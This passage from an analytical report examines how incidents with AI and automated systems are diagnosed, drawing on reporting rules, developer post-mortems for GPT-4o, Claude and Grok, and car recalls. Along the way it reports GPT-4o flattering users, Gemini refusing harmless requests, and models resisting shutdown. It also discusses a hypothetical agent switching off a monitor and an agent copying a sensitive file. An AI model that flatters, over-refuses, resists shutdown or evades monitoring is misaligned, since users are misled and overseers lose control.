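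The study measured how often incidents happen rather than why, but it still matters for causes because people often count the causes in a database to decide which are most common. If news coverage is a poor guide to the number of crashes, it is probably also a poor guide to the share that each fault causes. A failure that kills someone will attract reporters, while the same failure on an empty road may never enter the database. The database also lacks a comparison with systems that had the same fault but did no harm, which Perrow found missing from accident investigations too.

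### What reporting forms ask about causes

Better reports could fill some of these gaps. Sidhu and colleagues compared three reporting forms that governments or companies could use: the OECD's framework, a European Commission draft to support the EU's AI Act, and a proposal from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

| Form | Questions about the cause | Information about the system |
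|---|---|---|
| European Commission | What went wrong, and what is the likely cause? A final report gives the root cause. | Product identifiers, software and firmware versions |
| OECD | Was the system a direct cause or a contributing factor? Was there misuse, human error or too much reliance on the system? Did the data, the model or the wider system fail? | How and where people used it, how autonomous it was, and whether several systems interacted |
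| CSET | Detailed categories from the start | Technical documents about the model, its training data and the whole system |

The Commission's approach suits the early days of an investigation, when a detailed questionnaire would encourage people to guess. But a company may answer an open question with a sentence such as "the model gave an incorrect output", which repeats what happened. The OECD's questions make it easier to report causes that work together. If a failure required both a model update and a new prompt, a company could list each as a contributing factor, whereas a question about "the likely cause" could lead it to choose one.

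The forms also differ in how well they record changes to a system. The Commission's request for software versions would help investigators find the right copy of a model. But a version number is useful only if the operator changes it with every update, and it may not cover the system prompt, the retrieved documents or the tools. CSET's documents would describe the model more fully, but developers typically write them before release, so they may not match the system on the day of the incident.

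Sidhu and colleagues trace these differences to a disagreement about what reports are for. A short form is enough if an authority only needs to know which incidents to investigate, but researchers who want to analyse causes directly from the reports need far more information, including facts that the company may not yet know.

### Which incidents companies must report

The AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, which it defines by their consequences:

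- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The deadline is two days for a disruption of infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for other cases. Engineers will often have to write the first report before they know the cause. Even in the GPU clusters, where most faults were familiar, the median incident took slightly more than two days to resolve.

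California's law on the most capable AI models, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident involve harm: someone gains access to a model's weights and this leads to death or injury, a catastrophic risk materialises, or a developer loses control of a model that then causes death or injury. The fourth kind requires no harm. It covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

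To apply this last definition, a developer has to interpret the model's behaviour before deciding whether to report it. Suppose an agent switches off a monitoring program while freeing up memory for a task. It may have been concealing what it was doing, or treating the program like any other process. As with the models that resisted shutdown, the logs may fit both explanations. A developer that favours the innocent explanation might never file a report, and outsiders could not then check its diagnosis. The EU's definition avoids this problem because it depends on the harm, but it misses dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone.

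Some of these duties will apply only after December 2026. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of a critical safety incident and takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The deadlines of two to fifteen days apply to providers of those systems, so most providers will probably not have to meet them before then. The Commission has published a separate reporting template for general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk.

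## Developers' own post-mortems

After an incident, some companies publish a post-mortem, a written account of what happened, why, and what they changed. The engineers who write it can usually read the logs, run earlier versions of the system, and undo a change to see whether the problem stops. Most recent post-mortems concern bad answers rather than injuries, so some fall outside the OECD's definition of an incident. They are still the most detailed public accounts of how developers look for the causes of problems in language models.

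### The update that made GPT-4o sycophantic

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, finishing the next day. The updated model flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

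OpenAI makes an update like this by testing many small adjustments separately and then combining them. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and the weight of each signal affects the model's final behavior. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

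Changes that are harmless alone could together make a model favor flattery. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while two new signals each give the frank answer 3 and the flattering one 9. If engineers add one new signal with a weight of 20%, the frank answer still scores higher, 7.0 to 6.6. If they add both at 20% each, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.0. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

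OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about its tone and style, and there was no pre-release test for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the evaluation and trial results over the testers, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a particularly weak check because one of its measures was thumbs-up ratings, which the developers had just trained the model to earn. The model would probably have done well whether or not its answers were better.

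Going back to the old version showed that the update was responsible, but not which part of it. Three changes can be combined in eight ways, and to compare them OpenAI would have had to train a model for each combination and measure how sycophantic it was. The company described no such experiment. It called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. Ezell and colleagues cite the case as one where the cause was not obvious even to the developer.

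Later writers have been less careful. *M-CARE* (2026), which describes misbehaviour by AI models in the form of medical case reports, presents overweighting user satisfaction as the established cause. Its source is OpenAI's public statements, so it adds no evidence. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) does support the general mechanism. It proves that optimising a model harder for reward makes it more sycophantic if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among its high-scoring answers. For instance, if 20% of a model's answers are sycophantic but 35% of its best-scoring ones are, training it to score higher will make sycophancy more common. This makes OpenAI's explanation plausible, but it can't show that the rewards in the April update favoured sycophantic answers in this way.

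### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI later traced a much less serious problem further into its training. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. This did not seem alarming at the time, but mentions rose again with GPT-5.4 and the company investigated further.

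The first useful clue was that most mentions of goblins came in responses to users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. Its system prompt asked for playful language, which explained some of the difference. The researchers then compared answers to the same training task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, a reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creature words higher.

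The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, so it didn't explain the goblins in ordinary conversations. OpenAI therefore counted goblin mentions throughout training, with and without the prompt. They rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, and the company concluded that the habit had spread from conversations with the prompt to those without it. It also suspected a feedback loop in which the model's answers, including those that mentioned goblins, became training data for later versions. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

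This is much better evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-4o, partly because mentions of goblins are easy to count. To run the same comparison for sycophancy, researchers would first need a reliable way to identify sycophantic answers.

But OpenAI did not report training a model without the suspect reward to see whether the habit disappeared. The parallel rise in mentions fits its explanation, but something else in training could have increased both. Mentions fell when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. This mainly confirms the effect of the prompt, since people kept using a model that the same reward had shaped. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them in Codex, its programming agent. It hasn't explained why a reward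 for nerdiness favoured goblins.

### Three faults in Claude's servers

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse. Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and eventually found three separate faults, none of them in the models' weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the following history. (TPUs are Google's AI chips, and a compiler translates a program into instructions for a chip.)

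| Fault | Began | What happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | 5 August | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Corrected from 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September |
| Misconfigured TPU servers | 25 August | Answers in English contained Thai or Chinese characters, and code contained obvious errors | Reversed on 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | The software sometimes discarded the most probable token | Reversed on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

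Each fault made the others harder to identify because they overlapped in time but affected different models and platforms. Even a single fault could produce contradictory reports. One fault sent some requests to the wrong server, and the user's next messages were then likely to go there too, so some people had a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. While this fault was active, about 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. On Google's cloud service, the fault affected less than 0.0004% of requests, so someone who tested Claude there would almost certainly have found nothing wrong.

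On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they distributed requests between servers. The change accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. Complaints jumped on the day of the change, but the engineers didn't immediately connect the two.

Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the evaluations were too noisy. The routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, so even if all of them had produced wrong answers, the model's accuracy would have fallen by less than a percentage point. For a model that normally scores 80% on a 1,000-question test, chance alone gives a standard error of about 1.3 points.

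Reading the bad conversations would have been a more direct way to find the faults, but Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers can do this, particularly if the user hasn't submitted the conversation as feedback. The company says this kept engineers from examining interactions they needed to reproduce the bugs. There is no obvious way to have both full user privacy and a full investigation.

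The compiler bug's history goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic discovered that its TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero. Engineers added a workaround, and in August 2025 they traced the problem to steps in the calculation that ran at different levels of precision. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 0.414 and 0.412, a step that keeps three digits will rank the first one higher, but a step that keeps two digits will treat them as equal and may pick the other. The engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also been masking a different bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. Without the workaround, this method sometimes returned completely wrong results.

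The bug appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes. Batch size also affects whether a server gives the same answer twice. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools. They eventually isolated it in a short program that gave wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on ordinary processors. This is about as strong as evidence gets in these cases, because other engineers could reproduce the error by running the program, without using Claude.

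The evidence for some other conclusions is weaker. Anthropic never reproduced the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there as a precaution. It linked the bug to Opus 3 because users' complaints about that model were consistent with the bug. Yet Anthropic wrote that the problems users reported were "due to infrastructure bugs alone". It has good evidence that the three faults made answers worse, but it would be hard for anyone to show that they explain every complaint, especially when engineers couldn't read many of the conversations.

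### Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic began a similar investigation in March 2026, after users complained about Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again attributes the problems to three changes that overlapped in time. All three were in the software and settings around the model, and developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long pauses sometimes made the program look frozen. Its tests had shown that the medium setting gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits for most tasks. Users disliked the trade-off, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. The program was working as configured, so an engineer looking for a bug would not have found one.

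A change made on 26 March contained a bug. To save processing, the software was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. Claude continued working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The bug also made the servers process more text from scratch. Anthropic thinks this is why other users complained of reaching their usage limits too quickly, a symptom that seems to have little to do with forgetfulness.

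The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the program displayed Claude's reasoning, suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Afterwards, it asked two of its models to review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not find it. The company already knew about the bug, tested the models on no others, and gave no figure for false alarms, so the result is weak evidence of how useful Opus 4.7 would have been at the time.

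Finally, on 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt instructing Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers used a wider range of tests and removed lines from the prompt to measure each one's effect, a method called ablation. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

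A 3% drop on one test is not strong evidence by itself. If engineers run enough tests, some scores will fall by chance, and Anthropic published neither the number of tests nor the margin of error. The drop is somewhat more convincing because it appeared in two models on the same test. Deleting a line has almost no downside, so the company didn't need to be certain before doing it. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints reflected real problems and that the models had not caused them.

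### Instructions to Grok

Changing an instruction can also cause much more serious failures. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI that runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In one example from Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, a user had asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

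xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before publishing an explanation. It said that at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, which directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI added that this had circumvented its review process for prompts, and that it had reversed the change.

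xAI's explanation fits the symptoms well because an instruction about one political topic could easily make a chatbot raise that topic where it doesn't belong. But VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* called the statement far from precise about the culprit and the technical details. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) pointed out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. xAI also did not clarify whether the May change caused remarks in which Grok questioned the number of people killed in the Holocaust.

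In Rasmussen's terms, xAI stopped its investigation at a person's action. Someone who continued would ask why one person could change a public chatbot's instructions without approval, particularly after the incident in February. xAI partly addressed this by promising checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and by publishing Grok's prompts.

On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes a detailed explanation from xAI. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to the code that feeds Grok added outdated instructions to its input. The update was live for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the chatbot. Engineers then used ablation to identify three lines responsible. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct,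 to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to go along with earlier posts in a conversation, including hateful ones. *Groks instructies*, a web page that reproduces the statement, reports that xAI then deleted the instructions and simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the offensive replies, to confirm that Grok no longer responded in the same way.

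Ablation followed by a replay of the original inputs is a good method, but xAI published no results from either step. xAI's account can be disputed on two points.

xAI said that the root cause of Grok's praise for Hitler was independent of the underlying language model. The faulty update may have been, but Grok's response to it depended on the model. An instruction to be engaging and unafraid of giving offence doesn't mention Hitler, and a different model might have followed it without praising him. xAI could have tested this by giving the same instructions to another model. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, pointed to training. Language models first learn from unfiltered online data, and he thought the changes to Grok had encouraged it to reproduce toxic content. On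 this view, both the training and the instructions contributed.

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had also updated Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend to say that it should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". According to NPR, xAI removed this directive on 8 July, the same day that it disabled the chatbot. xAI did not include the directive in its later list of the lines responsible. The timing supports xAI's explanation, because the worst posts came after the 7 July update and not over the weekend. But xAI removed both sets of instructions, so the end of the offensive posts doesn't show whether the directive contributed. Engineers would have to test each set separately to find out.

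### Fast remedies and well-understood causes

These cases differ both in how quickly the developer acted and in how well it could establish the cause.

| Incident | Change blamed | Best evidence for the cause | Time from the change to the last remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | Several training changes in combination | Problem ended with the return to the old model | About 5 days |
| Goblins | A reward used in training | Comparison of rewards, and counts of mentions during training | Months, and the habit persisted in the next model |
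| Claude's servers | Three faults in serving | Reversal, and a short program that reproduced one fault | About 6 weeks |
| Claude Code | A default setting, a bug and a prompt | Reversal, and removal of lines from the prompt | Nearly 7 weeks |
| Grok, May | A prompt | Reversal | Hours |
| Grok, July | Added instructions | Removal of lines, and replay of the original threads | 16 hours until shutdown |

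The speed of the response seems to have depended mostly on how obvious the failure was. People notice at once when a chatbot praises Hitler in public. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update within a few days, without knowing exactly what had gone wrong. The faults in Claude's servers lasted much longer because they were intermittent and looked like ordinary bad luck, although engineers eventually traced one of them to a single operation.

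Developers understood the cause better when they could change it separately, as they could with a line of a prompt or an update to the serving software. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the suspected cause in either of its cases. Its explanations for the sycophancy and the goblins are therefore hypotheses, though the one for the goblins has much better support.

Reversing a change is less informative when other things change at about the same time. Anthropic removed its three serving faults over two weeks, so an improvement in Claude's answers during that time could have come from any of the fixes. Engineers could tell the faults apart because each left different traces, such as Thai characters in an English answer.

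### What companies choose to disclose

Companies also decide which incidents get a post-mortem. In all of these cases users had complained, usually in public, so the company had something to explain. A failure that nobody outside the company notices may never be written up, so post-mortems over-represent conspicuous failures, just as the collections of incidents over-represent those with documented causes.

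A company may also have reasons to prefer one explanation to another. Anthropic wrote that it never lowers model quality because of demand or server load. This may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it. Similarly, xAI may find it more comfortable to blame a rogue employee or outdated code than the way it trained Grok. Admissions that embarrass the company are easier to believe. For example, OpenAI admitted that it released the update despite its testers' doubts, and Anthropic admitted that its evaluations missed problems users could see.

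Outside pressure sometimes leads to more disclosure. Willison (2025) criticised OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, as "relatively thin". He was delighted with the longer account OpenAI published three days later, which he compared to a good post-mortem of an outage.

Outsiders can occasionally check a diagnosis. In October 2025 OpenAI investigated complaints that Codex was getting worse. The resulting report, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025), found no conclusive large problem and blamed a combination of shifts in behaviour and smaller faults. Fitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, describes a fault that was still there when the report came out. A security change in the 1 October release had altered some of the settings that Codex passed to the programs it started, so they could behave differently from when the user ran them. Fitch found that the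 fault produced no obvious error message and occurred only in the released version and on computers set up in certain ways. He reported it in January 2026 with steps to reproduce it, and his timeline dates the fix to the next day.

This is Fitch's own account, and it doesn't show how many of the complaints the fault had caused. But it is good evidence that a company can search for faults, publish its findings and still miss one. Fitch could find the fault because the code for this part of Codex is public. Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for the sycophantic GPT-4o update, because the reward signals used to train the model are not public.

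## What follow-up of repairs shows

A repair tests the diagnosis behind it, because removing the real cause of a failure should stop the failure or make it rarer. Most post-mortems come out too early to include the result, which may take months of ordinary use to emerge. A repair also changes the system, so it can cause regressions like any other update.

The best public records of what happens after a repair are about cars. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and describe its remedy. If failures continue, NHTSA can open a "recall query" to find out whether the remedy was adequate. When the defect is in software, the remedy is often a remote update.

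### How many clean trials a repair needs

Suppose an assistant gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 1,000 requests, and engineers change its system prompt to prevent this. They then try 500 requests and see no dangerous answers. Even if the change had done nothing, they would have had a 61% chance of this result.

In general, if a system fails at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

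(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If engineers see one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and they need about 4,700 trials to support the same claim.

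The trials must also be independent and drawn from the conditions of use. If engineers replay 30 conversations 100 times each, and the failure depends mainly on the conversation, they have closer to 30 independent trials than 3,000, and the bound is about 10%. If the failure happens only in long conversations and the tests are all short, running more of them won't reveal it.

### Waymo and the school buses

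On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a stopped school bus, then drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm, a folding stop sign. Waymo later identified this as the first known case of a defect it describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The defect came from two features that caused trouble only in combination. The older one kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The second, in a software release dated 20 August, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that release, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way.

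Waymo's engineers worked this out in October. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated all 3,067 affected cars so that they would no longer prioritize clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. It knew of no collisions linked to the defect and 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers in this situation, and that the company declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

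The diagnosis was specific and the repair matched it, but the violations continued. The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) had counted 19 since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo assured the district in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the repair, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November. However, Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, reported that the total had reached 24 by mid-January, including a violation on 12 January, when every car had the update.

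The district had been counting about 1.5 violations a week. If its buses ran for six weeks between the two totals, the old rate would have produced about nine more violations, but the district counted five. Chance alone would produce five or fewer about 12% of the time, so these figures are little evidence of whether the update helped.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers, gave a preliminary account of the 12 January incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent the company's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the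 bus.

This car had stopped, and it moved only after a human agent gave it false information. The November repair may therefore have worked as Waymo intended. But from the roadside the incident looked much like the ones in September, and anyone counting violations would count it the same way. The agent's mistake only partly explains the incident, so an investigator would also want to know why the agent made it and why the car needed to ask about a bus with flashing red lights.

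In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into school bus safety violations, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the agency found that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the remedy was fully in place. It is investigating whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

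The repair may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, because the period after the repair was much longer than the period before. The faulty release reached most cars in mid-September 2025, about nine weeks before Waymo finished the update. Suppose there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 35 weeks of school. Most would have come after the repair, yet the weekly rate would have fallen by about 60%. Outsiders can't do this calculation with the real figures because NHTSA marked the total count as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). A better calculation would divide incidents by the number of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars met. Mileage is a cruder measure of exposure; the fleet was driving about two million miles a week when NHTSA began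 its first inquiry in October 2025.

Waymo's claim of no citations since March is stronger evidence than it may seem. The rule of three also works for periods of time, so if Austin's buses ran for 20 weeks between March and November, the 95% upper bound is 3/20, or 0.15 citations a week, a tenth of the rate at which the district had been recording violations. The comparison assumes that the district still records and cites violations as before. Waymo was also running software with later improvements by then, so the months without citations can't show that the November 2025 update was adequate. The violations in January suggest that something else still needed fixing.

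### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Waymo traced its defect to particular features of its software. The defect behind Tesla's December 2023 recall also involved drivers. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, steers and controls speed, but the driver has to supervise it constantly.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes the agency's review of 956 crashes. NHTSA set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. It does not report how many crashes it excluded for each reason, so readers can't tell how many relevant ones it missed for lack of data. People died in 13 of the other 467 crashes. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot encouraged confidence by doing much of the driving, while its controls did too little to keep drivers attentive.

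Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars and issued a remedy with five parts:

- an optional way to switch on Autopilot with a single pull of the lever, so that a driver who accidentally overrides the steering also switches off the speed control and notices the car slowing down
- stricter checks on attention near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches on Autopilot
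- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings
- larger and more visible alerts on some models

In April 2024, NHTSA opened a recall query because of crashes in cars that already had the remedy. Its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, sorts 20 of these crashes into the same three types as the earlier ones.

| Type of crash | Before the recall | With the remedy installed |
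|---|---|---|
| The front of the car hit a vehicle, person or obstacle | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| The car lost its grip on a slippery road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| The driver overrode the steering without meaning to | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |
| Total | 467 | 20 |

If the remedy had prevented one type of crash much better than the others, the shares should have changed. They are almost identical, as one would expect if the remedy had either done nothing or prevented half the crashes of every type. Twenty crashes are also too few to detect anything but a large shift, since an observed share of 9 in 20 is compatible with a true share anywhere from 23% to 68%.

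To find out whether crashes became rarer, NHTSA needed to know how far people had driven, so it asked Tesla for the miles driven each week with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the remedy. The comparison would still be imperfect, because owners who install updates promptly may drive differently from those who don't.

The agency had other reasons for doubt. Its engineers compared cars before and after the update with the cabin camera covered, and found no difference in when the warnings to an inattentive driver began. Because this comparison was controlled, it is better evidence than the crash counts, although it covers only one condition. The single-pull option was off by default in cars that received the remedy as an update, and drivers could switch it on or off, even while driving. By January 2026, 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8%, had received the remedy, according to NHTSA's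 *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure counts installations, so it includes any car whose driver never turned the option on.

None of the five parts of the remedy deals directly with loss of grip on slippery roads, although almost a third of the crashes on which NHTSA based its diagnosis were of this kind. Tesla later released an update to reduce crashes from hydroplaning, when tyres lose contact with a wet road, but did not include it in the recall. NHTSA proposed to examine why in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the document that opened the query. Tesla also adjusted one part of the remedy after releasing it. These changes may well have made the cars safer, but they make it harder to tell what the recall itself achieved.

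### Removing a symptom

In 2015, Google Photos' automatic labelling tagged photographs of a Black software developer and his friend as "gorillas". Google apologised and stopped the service from using the label. When Wired tested Google Photos in 2018 with tens of thousands of animal pictures, the service could not find gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys. The New York Times found in 2023 that the restriction was still in place.

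This repair was certain to pass a direct test because the software could no longer produce the offensive label. An engineer could test a million photographs of people without learning whether the underlying model still confused people with apes. Google might reasonably have decided that finding gorillas wasn't worth any risk of repeating the insult. But the block didn't fix the cause, so an engineer who reused the model in another product might have carried the fault over.

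In the next case, Google went further and tried to correct a bias. Image generators tend to reproduce stereotypes in their training data, for example by showing almost every doctor as a white man. Google adjusted its Gemini chatbot to show a range of people, and in February 2024 users found that it depicted German soldiers in the Second World War as Black or Asian. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, and it began restoring the feature only in August.

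Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave two reasons. The adjustment did not allow for requests where showing a range of people was clearly wrong, and the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, refusing some harmless requests. Google had diagnosed the original bias correctly. Testing the adjustment on the requests it was meant for, such as "a doctor", would probably have shown that it worked. The failure appeared in requests it should not have affected, so testing a repair only on the failures that prompted it is not enough.

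### When the response makes the harm worse

Some systems respond to an incident before anyone has investigated it. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, and came to a stop. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision, because a stationary car in a traffic lane endangers others. The car pulled over because its software had wrongly classified the impact as one from the side. If the software had correctly classified it as a frontal collision with a person, the car would have stayed where it was. In the Waymo defect, too, a feature meant to keep the road clear moved a car that should have stayed still.

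Cruise recalled 950 cars in November and said that its updated software would have kept the car stationary in the October collision. Replaying one collision gives good evidence about that collision, but it can't show how often the software would misjudge others. Cruise also estimated that, without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, Cruise would need 30 million miles on the road without such a crash to show that the rate had fallen below one in 10 million miles, and 300 million to show that it had fallen below one in 100 million. A company can't realistically wait for that many miles, so for rare failures it has to rely on simulation and on an argument about the cause.

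### Evidence lost in the repair

The quickest responses often remove evidence that investigators need. Restarting a server clears its memory, and a new version of a model replaces the weights that failed. Deleting a chatbot's offensive posts protects readers but also removes the context in which it wrote them. If developers add the incident to the training data, the retrained model may pass a test on the original request for reasons unrelated to what caused the incident.

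Automatic responses can remove evidence within seconds. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that lets AI agents deal with their own incidents. In one example, an agent copies a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. Following a rule written in advance, it deletes the copy and checks that no other sensitive files are exposed, and the system then ends the task. This is the right way to limit a leak, but unless the operator keeps a separate log, an investigator will find no trace of the copy.

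Article 73 of the EU's AI Act addresses this problem for high-risk systems. After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate without delay, which includes assessing the risk and taking corrective action. But it must tell the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

The provider has to inform the authorities but does not have to wait for their permission. The restriction applies only to investigations that alter the system, and the same passage requires corrective action. But one act can be both an investigation and a corrective action. When OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o, for instance, it ended the harm and also tested whether the update was responsible. A cautious provider would inform the authorities before doing anything like this. An hour's delay would matter little, but if lawyers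 need three days to approve the message while a faulty system harms 100 people a day, 300 more people are harmed, which no improvement in the evidence is likely to justify.

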